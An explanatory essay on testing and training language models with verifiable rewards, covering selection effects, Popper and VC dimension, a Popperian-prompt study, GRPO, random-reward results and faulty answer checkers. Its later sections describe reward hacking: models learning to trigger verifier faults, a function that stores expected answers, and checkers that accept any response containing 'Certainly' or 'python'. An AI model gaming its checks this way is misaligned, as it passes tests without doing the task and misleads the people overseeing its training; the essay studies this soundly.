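The formula assumes that the tests were drawn independently of the program. Suppose instead that a model writes 20 functions, each wrong on its own random 2 percent of inputs, and a developer runs them all on the same 100 tests and keeps one that passes. Each function passes with probability 0.98^100, or about 13 percent, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.867^20, or 94 percent. The tests would reject a single faulty function 87 percent of the time, but they reject all 20 only 6 percent of the time. More tests do not help if the number of attempts also grows enough. With 228 tests and 500 such functions, at least one faulty function passes 99 percent of the time.

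Statisticians disagree about how selection affects the evidence. For a Bayesian, a function's passes mean the same thing whether or not nineteen others failed, provided that the functions were written independently and the prior probability of a correct function is already known. In practice, the nineteen failures show that this model seldom writes a correct function, which makes a fault in the survivor more likely. On either view, a developer who sees only the survivor also needs to know about the failures.

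Passing a test is weaker evidence that a function is correct when the model was trained on that test, because the function is no longer written independently of it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes outputs that pass more probable, which may teach the model to write a correct sorting function but can also favour functions with faults the tests don't cover. In the extreme case, a function that stores the expected answers always passes the tests and fails on all other inputs. The tests have no severity against that fault because they cannot detect it. Models do learn to exploit tests in such ways.

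A tester can restore the original figures by drawing new tests after the developer has finished the function. A hundred new tests again have an 87 percent chance of exposing a fault that affects 2 percent of inputs. The new tests work only once, because a developer who keeps submitting functions until one passes is selecting on those tests too.

### Popper's dimension and the VC dimension

Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of prediction from examples, can sometimes give a guarantee even when someone has chosen a rule to fit the data, but only if there is a limit on how flexible the available rules are. Corfield and two colleagues, one of them Vapnik, compare the usual measure of flexibility, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, with a measure of falsifiability in Popper's book.

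Suppose someone plots people by height and weight and looks for a straight line with the men on one side and the women on the other. If there are three people and their points do not all lie on one line, some straight line separates the men from the women, whichever of them are men. No line separates four people at the corners of a square if the men are at two opposite corners and the women at the other two. Every other arrangement of four points also has some labelling of the points as men and women that no line separates. The VC dimension of a set of rules is the largest number of points that can be placed so that, for every possible labelling, some rule in the set fits it. For straight lines in a plane, it is three.

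If one of the available rules would have fitted the data however they turned out, the fit is no evidence that the chosen rule is right. So finding a line that separates three well-placed people shows nothing, but finding one that separates 3,000 is impressive. The theory turns this into a guarantee of the form "with probability x, the rule will be at least y accurate on new cases from the same source". Here y depends on x, the number of examples, the errors the rule made on them and the VC dimension. If the dimension is infinite, the theory gives no guarantee of this kind. The class of all programs that answer yes or no has infinite dimension, because for any finite set of questions and answers, some program stores the answers. So if training can select any program, agreement with the training tests cannot by itself support such a guarantee.

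Popper's measure resembles the VC dimension but sets a stricter condition. He defines the dimension of a theory as the largest number d such that no d observations of a given kind can refute it. The theory that some straight line separates the men from the women has dimension two, because no two people can refute it, but three people on one line will if the person in the middle differs in sex from the other two. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can fit however they are labelled, provided the points are well placed, while Popper's measure requires the rules to fit them wherever they are placed. In three dimensions, with planes in place of lines, the VC dimension rises to four and Popper's stays at two.

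Corfield and colleagues conclude that Popper made real mistakes unless one reads him generously. He gave the theory that planets move in ellipses a dimension of five, but three positions on an orbit that lie exactly in a straight line would refute it. He also tied falsifiability to the number of adjustable quantities in a formula and described sine waves as simple. A rule that labels points by whether a sine wave is above or below zero has only one adjustable quantity, its frequency, yet its VC dimension is infinite.

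Their sine example is slightly overstated, however. They claim that these rules can fit any labelling of any finite set of points, but no frequency fits points at 1, 2, 3 and 4 labelled plus, plus, minus, plus. The VC dimension is still infinite, because there are better-placed sets of every size that the rules can fit under any labelling. But four observations can refute the sine theory, so by Popper's own definition it was not absurd to call it falsifiable.

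On their more charitable reading, Popper was describing a different activity. The learning theorist receives data passively and wants to know how accurate a rule will be on more data of the same kind, while Popper's scientist actively looks for cases that would refute the theory. After finding a woman and a man with certain measurements, the scientist searches for a woman further along the same line, because she would refute the theory at once. *On the relations and differences between Popper dimension, exclusion dimension and VC-dimension*, a follow-up that Schölkopf co-wrote, finds a closer though still distant match in a branch of learning theory where the learner chooses which cases to ask about.

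The two approaches also differ on scope. For Popper, extending a claim from short lists to all lists makes it more falsifiable, since there are more places to find a counterexample. In learning theory, extending the domain of a class of rules can raise its VC dimension but never lower it, and a higher VC dimension makes the class harder to refute.

Random testing and deliberately searching for faults are both useful for judging an AI system's outputs, and neither replaces the other. Random testing estimates how often a program is likely to fail on ordinary inputs, but it seldom finds a rare fault. The researchers who crashed TimSort found its fault by working out where the code must break. But a search that finds no fault doesn't provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how likely the search was to succeed.

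### A prompt that asks for severe tests

Some programmers now try to build Popper's method into their prompts. One popular kind of prompt tells the model to treat its program as a conjecture, devise severe tests against it and revise it before answering. İşcan tested whether such a prompt improves code, and publicly recorded the hypotheses and the thresholds for success before collecting the data, much as Popper would have required.

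The study compared the full prompt with three alternatives. The first was the task alone. The second kept the Popperian headings but removed the procedures beneath them. The third was a placebo of the same length as the full prompt that gave general good-practice advice without mentioning Popper's ideas. İşcan then ran the resulting programs against the HumanEval+ tests.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6, one attempt | Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, best of eight |
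|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 34.8% |
| Full Popperian prompt | 95.7% | 56.7% |
| Headings only | 95.7% | 56.7% |
| Placebo | 96.9% | 54.3% |

İşcan had predicted that the full prompt would raise the stronger model's score by at least five points, but it rose by 0.6. A model that already scores 95.1 percent would have needed an almost perfect score to gain five points, so this half of the experiment was unlikely to detect a real benefit. A pilot on seven problems had suggested a gain of 14 points, which disappeared on the full set.

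The small model, with half a billion parameters, had plenty of room to improve, and its score rose with the full prompt. But the headings alone produced the same total, and the placebo came within 2.4 points of it. The full prompt's specific instructions therefore added no detectable benefit, although the uncertainty allows for a gain of up to about six points over the headings. A problem also counted as solved if any of eight attempts passed, and a user without the tests would not know which attempt to choose. On a single attempt, the full prompt raised the score from 5.5 to 37.2 percent, but İşcan did not collect single-attempt scores for the headings or the placebo.

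Some of the small model's gain may come from presenting its code properly rather than from programming better. The headings came with instructions about the form of the answer, and the grader had to extract a function from each answer before running it.

Scores from a language model judge, by contrast, made the prompt look effective. On a separate set of outputs, İşcan had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score substance out of 20, and the average rose from 4.6 without a prompt to 14.4 with the full one. İşcan then gave the judge a text that contained only the headings about severity, with no code or procedure. The text scored 10, compared with an average of 14 for genuine outputs under those headings. The judge was highly consistent when it scored the same output again, so repeating the scoring would not have revealed the problem. This part of the study used only three hand-written cases, and İşcan treats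 it as exploratory.

The small model did no better at judging its own work. When it used a Popperian rubric to choose among its eight attempts, its choices passed 25.6 percent of the time, compared with an expected 24.9 percent for a random choice. This is unsurprising, since the model was asked to devise tests but could not run them. A severe test requires running the program on inputs that a faulty program would probably fail. The experiment tested one family of prompts on two models, so it leaves open whether a model that can run its own tests would benefit from the same instructions.

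### Claims that outsiders cannot test

Claims about AI systems can also escape refutation. Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, argues that many recent reports of language models reasoning or discovering new science do not meet Popper's standard. He describes four obstacles:

- Outsiders cannot search the training data, so they cannot tell whether a supposed discovery was already there, perhaps in another language or formulation.
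- Companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat the experiment.
- Reports generally omit the full conversation with the model, which would show how much the scientists supplied through their prompts.
- Reports also leave out failed attempts, and do not establish what the same researchers could have achieved without the model.

The last point is the selection problem again, because one success in a single attempt is much better evidence of ability than one success in 500 attempts. Mossel proposes that anyone who makes such a claim should publish the training algorithm, the training data with a tool for searching it, the model and the full transcript. For claims that AI made scientists more efficient, he also wants to know who worked on the project and what resources they had.

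Mossel is right about the evidence, but he uses Popper's term too broadly. "The model found this proof without having seen it before" is falsifiable in Popper's logical sense, because finding the proof in the training data would contradict it. The claim is hard to test because a company holds the data. Popper also wants tests that other people can carry out and effects that they can reproduce, and by that standard Mossel's complaint is fair. By contrast, no amount of data could refute the claim that a model shows "some level of general intelligence" unless someone states what a model without it would fail to do.

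Full disclosure would make these claims much easier to test, but partial disclosure would often help too. A company could preserve the exact version of the model, release every transcript including the failures, and let outsiders pose unpublished problems. Mossel's obstacles also don't affect some claims, such as whether a proof is valid, which mathematicians can check without knowing how anyone found it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), an OpenAI model solved a famous open mathematical problem in one attempt in May 2026, and scientists are far from settling whether such systems reason. The answer to a publicly unsolved problem is less likely to have been in the training data, though Mossel's point about unfamiliar formulations still applies.

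## Training a model against an automatic check

A model's score on tests it trained on is weak evidence of what it can do elsewhere. Such training can still improve the model, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) depends on this. The calculation that turns a verifier's verdicts into model updates is short, but what the model gains is harder to determine, because in some well-known experiments much of the improvement appeared even with random rewards.

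### One training step

For the earlier prompt, which asks for the sum of the primes below 20, the policy generates several responses, say eight, and the verifier gives each one 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. Lambert explains that the model usually puts its final answer inside a marked box, so a simple search pattern can find it regardless of the reasoning. For a programming task, a response normally gets 1 only if it passes every test, although some developers give partial credit for the share of tests passed.

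The training program must then convert the eight rewards into changes to the model. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each response with the others in its group. Gupta and Joshi give the formula for what is called the response's advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of the eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero.

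| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

A rare success gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. When all the attempts in a group succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Such groups are common. A model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time will fail all eight attempts 66 percent of the time, and one that solves it 20 percent of the time will still do so 17 percent of the time. Many developers therefore have the model try each problem before training, perhaps 16 times, and keep only the problems it solves on 20 to 80 percent of its attempts. DAPO, a variant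 of GRPO, filters out the uniform groups during training.

RLVR therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. If the model never solves a problem, even a perfect verifier gives no reward for it to learn from. This fits Lambert's observation that RLVR seems to have become practical only with the leading models from about 2024 onwards.

The verifier does not check the reasoning, and the advantage applies to the whole response. If a response reaches the correct answer, 77, despite a mistaken step, training makes that step more probable along with the rest.

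The reward often includes more than the check. Lambert notes that several developers add small rewards for putting the reasoning in a required format or for not switching languages halfway, and some penalize long answers. Many also drop RLHF's usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, partly because they consider a check harder to exploit than a reward model. Training may go through the same problems hundreds or thousands of times, whereas training by imitation usually goes through its examples once or twice.

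### How the method spread

Researchers rewarded language models for correct answers before the name RLVR existed. Lambert lists projects from 2022 and 2023 that did so. In September 2024, OpenAI presented o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. *Tulu 3* introduced the name RLVR that November. Its developers used RLVR as a short final stage on about 10,000 prompts, after training the model on about a million examples to imitate and about a million preference pairs.

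DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made the method prominent. Its developers first trained a model on more than 100,000 filtered samples of reasoning. They then ran RLVR on reasoning problems until the scores levelled off, and used the resulting model to produce about 800,000 examples for another round of imitation. They chose rule-based rewards partly because these resist reward hacking, and Gupta and Joshi consider that choice sound. But the last stage combined checks on reasoning problems with reward models for general requests, so predicted human preferences still helped shape the finished model.

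According to Gupta and Joshi, RLVR underpinned most open reasoning models by autumn 2026. The amount of training has also grown. Lambert describes a training run for Olmo 3 Think, a fully documented model, that took nearly four weeks on 220 graphics processors. Several developers now train separate specialist models for different domains, each with extensive reinforcement learning, then train one final model to reproduce what the specialists do. Kimi K3 had nine specialists, and Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten each. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude do not publish their full training recipes, so outsiders know less about how much of that training relies on automatic checks.

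### New abilities or better odds

RLVR makes models more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether the trained model can solve any problem that the base model (the model before RLVR) could not.

They measured this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers passes the check. Researchers usually estimate it by sampling more than k answers per problem. For example, if two of eight answers pass, the chance that four chosen at random include at least one that passes is 1 − 15/70, or 79 percent.

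The model that does best with one attempt per problem may not do best with many. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 5 percent of its attempts, while the trained model solves one of them on 90 percent of its attempts and never solves the other. With one attempt, the base model averages 5 percent and the trained model 45 percent. With 128 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, but the trained model still solves only one.

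Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several model families and in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained counterpart by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. They also found that the base models could already produce the kinds of reasoning that the trained models used. They concluded that current RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but also makes it lose some of them. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger one, did add new ways of reasoning.

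One weakness of pass@k in mathematics is that a model can guess the right answer. Answers in the AIME, an American school competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. Among the hardest arithmetic problems that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one correct answer with sound reasoning. Among hard AIME problems, the figure was five out of six, excluding one unclear case. These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains all the successes, but they cover few problems.

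*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the reply from Microsoft Research Asia, is mainly about guessing. The researchers counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They had a smaller language model judge the reasoning several times and read some of the disputed cases themselves. By ordinary pass@k, their 32-billion-parameter base model caught up with the trained one, much as Yue and colleagues had found. By the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was largest on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended.

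They also offer a theorem on why a reward for answers can improve reasoning that nobody checks. Let α be the probability that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer, β the same probability for flawed reasoning, and p the share of responses with sound reasoning. The mean reward is pα + (1 − p)β, so on average:

reward for sound reasoning − mean reward = (1 − p)(α − β)

reward for flawed reasoning − mean reward = −p(α − β)

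As long as sound reasoning passes the check at a higher rate (α) than flawed reasoning (β), sound reasoning has a positive advantage on average and flawed reasoning a negative one. If 20 percent of responses use sound reasoning, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, then in a large group the average advantage is +1.46 for sound reasoning and −0.36 for flawed reasoning. A lucky guess still earns the full reward, but guesses pass less often than sound reasoning, so training gradually makes them rarer.

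The theorem does not apply where a false belief leads to the right answer as reliably as sound reasoning does. It also does not guarantee that better reasoning on the training problems will carry over to others, although Wen, Liu and colleagues observed that it did. Their training run did not eliminate flawed reasoning. After 400 steps, the model answered most of the well-learned training questions correctly almost every time, yet for a typical question about 30 percent of those correct answers still relied on reasoning that the judge found flawed. By then every answer in a group was correct, so every advantage was zero and the check could not correct the remaining flaws.

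The stricter measure relies on a judge, and Wen, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model may have learned to write reasoning in which this particular judge finds no error. The risk is smaller than in the experiments where a policy trained against its evaluators, because this judge's verdicts never entered the reward. Wen, Liu and colleagues also trained a fresh copy of the base model to imitate the trained model's reasoning. The copy scored nearly as well as the trained model at one attempt, so the reasoning was worth learning from regardless of the judge's verdicts. But this doesn't show that the base model could never have produced such reasoning.

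The two teams disagree outright about programming, where a model can hardly pass a full set of tests by guessing. Yue and colleagues found that the models before training overtook the trained ones there too, while Wen, Liu and colleagues found a trained model that stayed ahead on most versions of a competitive programming benchmark. Both results may be right for the models each team tested, since the models and training recipes differed.

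In mathematics, the theorem is compatible with much of what Yue and colleagues claim, since making a model's existing sound reasoning more probable means that it finds existing solutions more often. How useful this is depends on whether the user can check the answers. Someone who can automatically test a thousand programs benefits from a model that gets one of them right, but someone who needs a single answer and cannot check it is much better off with the trained model, whether or not its ability is new.

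### When the rewards are random

Both teams assume that the trained model improves because of the check. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on this in *Spurious Rewards* by replacing the check with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4.

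This is surprising because a wrong answer is as likely as a correct one to receive a positive advantage, so random rewards should cancel out over many steps. According to Gupta and Joshi, however, the Llama and OLMo2 models in the study improved little or got worse. The gains also largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME problems.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how far one batch of responses can change the model. Suppose the limit is 20 percent. If the model gave a word a probability of 0.1 when it wrote the response, training stops raising that probability at 0.12 and stops lowering it at 0.08. For a word with a probability of 0.9, the lower limit is 0.72, but the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping can therefore limit random decreases in that word's probability but never random increases. On balance, training makes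 the model do more of what it already does most often. Qwen2.5-Math often works through problems in the style of computer code, which helps it. Other models may have less useful habits to amplify.

A rival explanation is contamination, meaning the test problems were already in the model's training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, which Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. On new problems that neither model could have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

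Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that random rewards can help even without contamination. Clipping makes a model more confident, they say, but is too weak to explain the gains, which they attribute to the model's strength. Random rewards mostly reinforce correct answers if seven of a model's eight answers are correct, but mostly reinforce mistakes if only one is. This explains why random rewards harm a strong model less, but it explains less directly why they improve it.

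In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations on newly generated arithmetic problems, whose answers the model could not have memorized. They used two saved versions of the same OLMo-2 model. The earlier version was saved at the end of general training on web text, and the later one shortly after the developers switched to a more selective mixture with task-focused material. The researchers had each version write a set of responses, assigned random rewards to the responses, and trained both versions on each set. Each row below summarizes 16 runs.

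| Responses written by | Version trained | Score before | Average change | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more than the earlier one from identical responses with identical rewards. Both versions had the same number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward, so that number cannot explain the difference. Contamination cannot fully explain it either. Mao and colleagues propose that the later version already had abilities it did not reliably use, and that almost any training could bring them out.

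They also replaced the questions in the training prompts with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve the mathematics problem and format the answer a certain way, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent on real problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23 percent. Some of the improvement to 68.5 percent may come from presenting answers in the form the checker expects.

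The best scores are more impressive than the averages, but picking the best of 16 runs by its score on problems with known answers uses a check, even if the training did not. Random rewards still produced a substantial average gain of 13.7 points, and did so outside the Qwen family.

These results affect how much of a reported gain can be credited to the check. On MATH-500, correct rewards produced a 29.1-point gain, but only about a quarter of it, 7.7 points, was beyond what random rewards produced. The two effects may overlap, so the check's contribution was not necessarily 7.7 points, but the 29.1-point gain alone is not enough to establish that it was larger. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers also report runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone, use more than one model family, and test on problems newer than the model. Using more than one model family is uncommon,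 and 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

The score before training needs the same scrutiny. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the figures in several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized evaluations of the same models, and found discrepancies. If a badly chosen prompt makes the original model look worse than it is, the training appears to achieve more than it did. They argue that a model trained to reason should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples, which improve its performance without any training.

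The stable gains on new problems in *Reasoning or Memorization?* are evidence that the check matters. Mao and colleagues found further evidence late in OLMo-2's general training, when correct rewards improved the model considerably and random rewards did little. At that stage the model was capable enough to learn from correct feedback but not to improve much without it. Its score before training with rewards did not reliably predict how much it could learn. Two versions that started at 3.5 percent reached 8.5 and 55 percent in their best runs with correct rewards.

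### Tasks without a check

Many chatbot requests have no answer key, so the value of RLVR depends partly on whether training on mathematics and programming improves a model at anything else. In his 2026 account, Lambert writes that the gains extend to unfamiliar questions and to some domains the models never trained on. He cites Magistral and MiMo-VL, two models that accept images, whose developers found that training on text-only reasoning problems could improve performance on tasks with images. He also cites *Tulu 3*, which used mathematics prompts for reinforcement learning and produced a model that kept its abilities across a broad range of other tasks.

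Keeping an ability is different from improving it, and image benchmarks often have answer keys too. Training on one task with an answer key can fail to improve performance on another task that has one. The trained model that Wen, Liu and colleagues studied did not improve on Minerva. They attribute this to training only on math problems with whole-number answers, whereas Minerva includes many physics questions and free-form answers.

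A habit of reasoning does carry over to tasks without an automatic check. Lambert also asked two DeepSeek models for a poem about goldfish. The one without reasoning training wrote the poem at once. R1 first wrote several paragraphs planning the images, the rhyme and how to avoid clichés, then wrote a longer and more ornate poem. The comparison shows that R1 approached the task differently, but not that its poem was better. It also cannot isolate the effect of RLVR, because R1's training included general examples and reward models based on preferences.

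Developers do not seem to rely on transfer alone. DeepSeek used those reward models for requests its checks did not cover, and the makers of the newer systems train a specialist for each domain. They would have less reason to do either if training on mathematics improved everything else equally well, though they might still want specialists for the extra performance.

A cleaner test would be to train one model only on checkable problems and compare its advice or writing before and after, with a copy trained on random rewards as a control. But there is no automatic check for advice or writing, so people or a judge model would have to decide which response was better, and they could pick one that only sounds better reasoned.

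## Faulty checkers and models that exploit them

Automatic checks avoid the problem of people rewarding whatever sounds better, but a verifier, like any program, has faults. The model encounters the same faults many thousands of times during training. The harm depends partly on how often the verifier errs, but more on whether the model can learn to trigger the errors.

### What answer checkers and tests get wrong

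A rule-based answer checker has to find the final answer in a response, convert it to a standard format and compare it with the key. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested how well four such checkers for mathematics recognize a correct answer written in a different form. Xin took 4,990 answers, 2,000 of them invented for the test, and rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or leaving a fraction unreduced. Any rejection therefore had to be a false negative, so nobody needed to judge individual cases.

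| Verifier | Rewrites accepted, all answers | Rewrites accepted, answers from real datasets |
|---|---|---|
| String comparison after tidying | 95.2% | 87.8% |
| String, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 57.5% |

Each verifier was responsible only for the kinds of answer it is meant to handle, so the number of rewrites ranged from 22,953 to 31,266, and Xin's description of this as a comparison on identical inputs is not quite right. Without the invented answers, the top two verifiers swap places and the gap between best and worst narrows from about 41 points to 31, although Xin writes that the ranking stays the same. The choice of verifier still clearly matters, since the two settings of Math-Verify, a single software library, disagreed on half of the rewrites.

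Many of the errors are trivial. Under Math-Verify's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures. The three-stage verifier returned no verdict on 12.7 percent of the rewrites, usually because it could not read the answer, but it accepted all the others. A training program that gives no reward when the verifier crashes would turn those cases into false negatives too.

The same verifier also accepts some wrong answers. It ignores differences of up to one part in ten thousand, so it accepts 10,001 when the key has 10,000. When Xin tested it on answers that were off by one, its average error rate was 16 percent, but it rejected all of them for correct answers below 10,000 and accepted all of them for correct answers of 10,000 or more.

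Xin's figures do not estimate how often verifiers err in training, because models do not produce all these rewrites equally often. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 real responses that a rule-based checker had rejected, which found that 38.5 percent were correct. This is the share of rejections that were mistaken. Xin treats a figure like this as a false negative rate, which is the share of correct responses that are rejected, and the two can differ widely. If the checker had accepted 40 percent of all responses, all correct, its false negative rate would be 37 percent, but if it had accepted 70 percent, again all correct, the rate would be 14 percent.

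Program tests more often fail by accepting wrong programs than by rejecting correct ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit by Rajan of two public collections of programming tasks, in which 25 to 28.5 percent of the tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. The auditor's program could keep revising a wrong solution until it passed. With a single attempt, the higher figure falls to 18.4 percent, according to Gupta and Joshi. Tests can also be too strict. When language models wrote replacement tests for the faulty tasks, 61.9 percent of the new tests rejected the known correct solution.

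Sometimes the verifier works as intended and the criterion is wrong. Rajan's audit includes SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that developers had screened for quality. In February 2026, OpenAI published its own audit of 138 of its problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4 percent of these, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. That is 16 percent of the whole set. OpenAI examined the problems where such faults were most likely, so the share among the rest is probably lower. In July, OpenAI also found faults in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind. In June 2026, the research organization Epoch AI issued a new version of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, that corrected errors in 42 percent of the problems.

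A more accurate verifier doesn't help when the answer key is wrong, because it only compares answers more accurately with the wrong key. These errors lasted for months or years in benchmarks that specialists had written and reviewed. Approving an answer key is a human judgment that fails in the same ways as approving an answer.

### Random errors

Suppose first that the verifier's errors are random, so that whether it errs depends only on whether the answer is correct. Let f be its false positive rate and n its false negative rate. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 1 − n, and a wrong one earns f. The difference is what training can learn from:

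J = (1 − n) − f = 1 − f − n

If a verifier has a false positive rate of 10 percent and a false negative rate of 20 percent, correct answers receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1. J is the difference, 0.7. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. If the verifier accepts 40 percent of wrong answers and rejects 60 percent of correct ones, both kinds receive 0.4 on average, so J is 0 and the rewards favour neither. When J is below 0, wrong answers receive more reward on average than correct ones, and training makes the model worse.

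Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. The errors change that too. In a large group:

average advantage of correct answers − average advantage of wrong answers = J / standard deviation of the rewards

The table applies this formula to two verifiers with the same J of 0.7 and their error rates exchanged.

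| Share of answers that are correct | No errors | 10% false positives, 20% false negatives | 20% false positives, 10% false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.86 | 1.58 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.58 | 1.86 |

False positives weaken the signal more when few answers are correct, because there are many wrong answers for the verifier to accept, and false negatives weaken it more when most answers are correct. An experiment by Rad and colleagues, as reported by Gupta and Joshi, fits the first case. A model trained on programming tasks with J at 0.3 scored 16.0 percent when most of the verifier errors were false negatives and 14.6 percent when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 percent without errors. False positives therefore lowered the score more at the same J, but the difference is small, and the formula suggests it could reverse for a model that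 already solves most of its problems.

Rad and colleagues conclude from their equations that, as long as J is above 0, random errors change how fast a model learns but not the accuracy it eventually reaches. A J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed with a perfect verifier. However, the model is only sure to reach the same accuracy if training continues indefinitely, and real training runs end long before that, as the experiment's lower final scores illustrate. The equations also show that false negatives slow the final stage by more than a constant factor. Without false negatives, ten times as much training leaves about a hundredth of the wrong answers, but with them it leaves about a tenth.

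Some models can learn despite many random errors in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues, who reversed all the rewards for 40 percent of the questions, which lowers J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82 to 72.02 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.85 percent without errors. It learned nothing when they reversed the rewards for half of the questions, which makes J 0. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were reversed for only 30 percent of the questions, even though J was 0.4. The formula therefore predicts the direction of training correctly for Qwen but not for Llama, so part of the tolerance for errors must come from the model.

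How the errors are spread also matters. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, reversing every reward in up to 15 percent of groups lowered performance by less than two points, while reversing 10 percent of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. This is probably because errors confined to whole groups leave most groups untouched, whereas reversing one individual reward in ten affects at least one response in 57 percent of groups of eight. In a third study, random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the amount of error. That study omitted clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one batch can change the model, and a short test suggested that restoring it would have recovered about six points.

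### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Two of the eight answers to the earlier primes question were correct. With a perfect verifier, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the verifier also accepts one of the wrong answers, the mean reward rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.484. Each of the three accepted answers then has an advantage of +1.29, and each of the five rejected ones −0.77, so training makes the wrongly accepted answer more probable, just as it does the correct ones.

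If the verifier accepted a wrong answer by chance, it will probably reject the next similar one, and the effect fades over many training steps. But if it accepted the answer because of its wording or format, it will accept the next similar one too. In the simplest case, training makes correct answers and wrongly accepted ones more common in the same proportion, until the policy gives two correct answers for every wrong one. Every answer then earns the full reward, so every advantage is zero and a third of the answers stay wrong.

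In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately built faults like this into a verifier. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can always compute the right answer to these sums, so they could track each model's true accuracy alongside the reward it received. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6 percent of the problems and OLMo3-7B solved 16.2 percent, at the sampling setting used in training. The table gives their accuracy after training.

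| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
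| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

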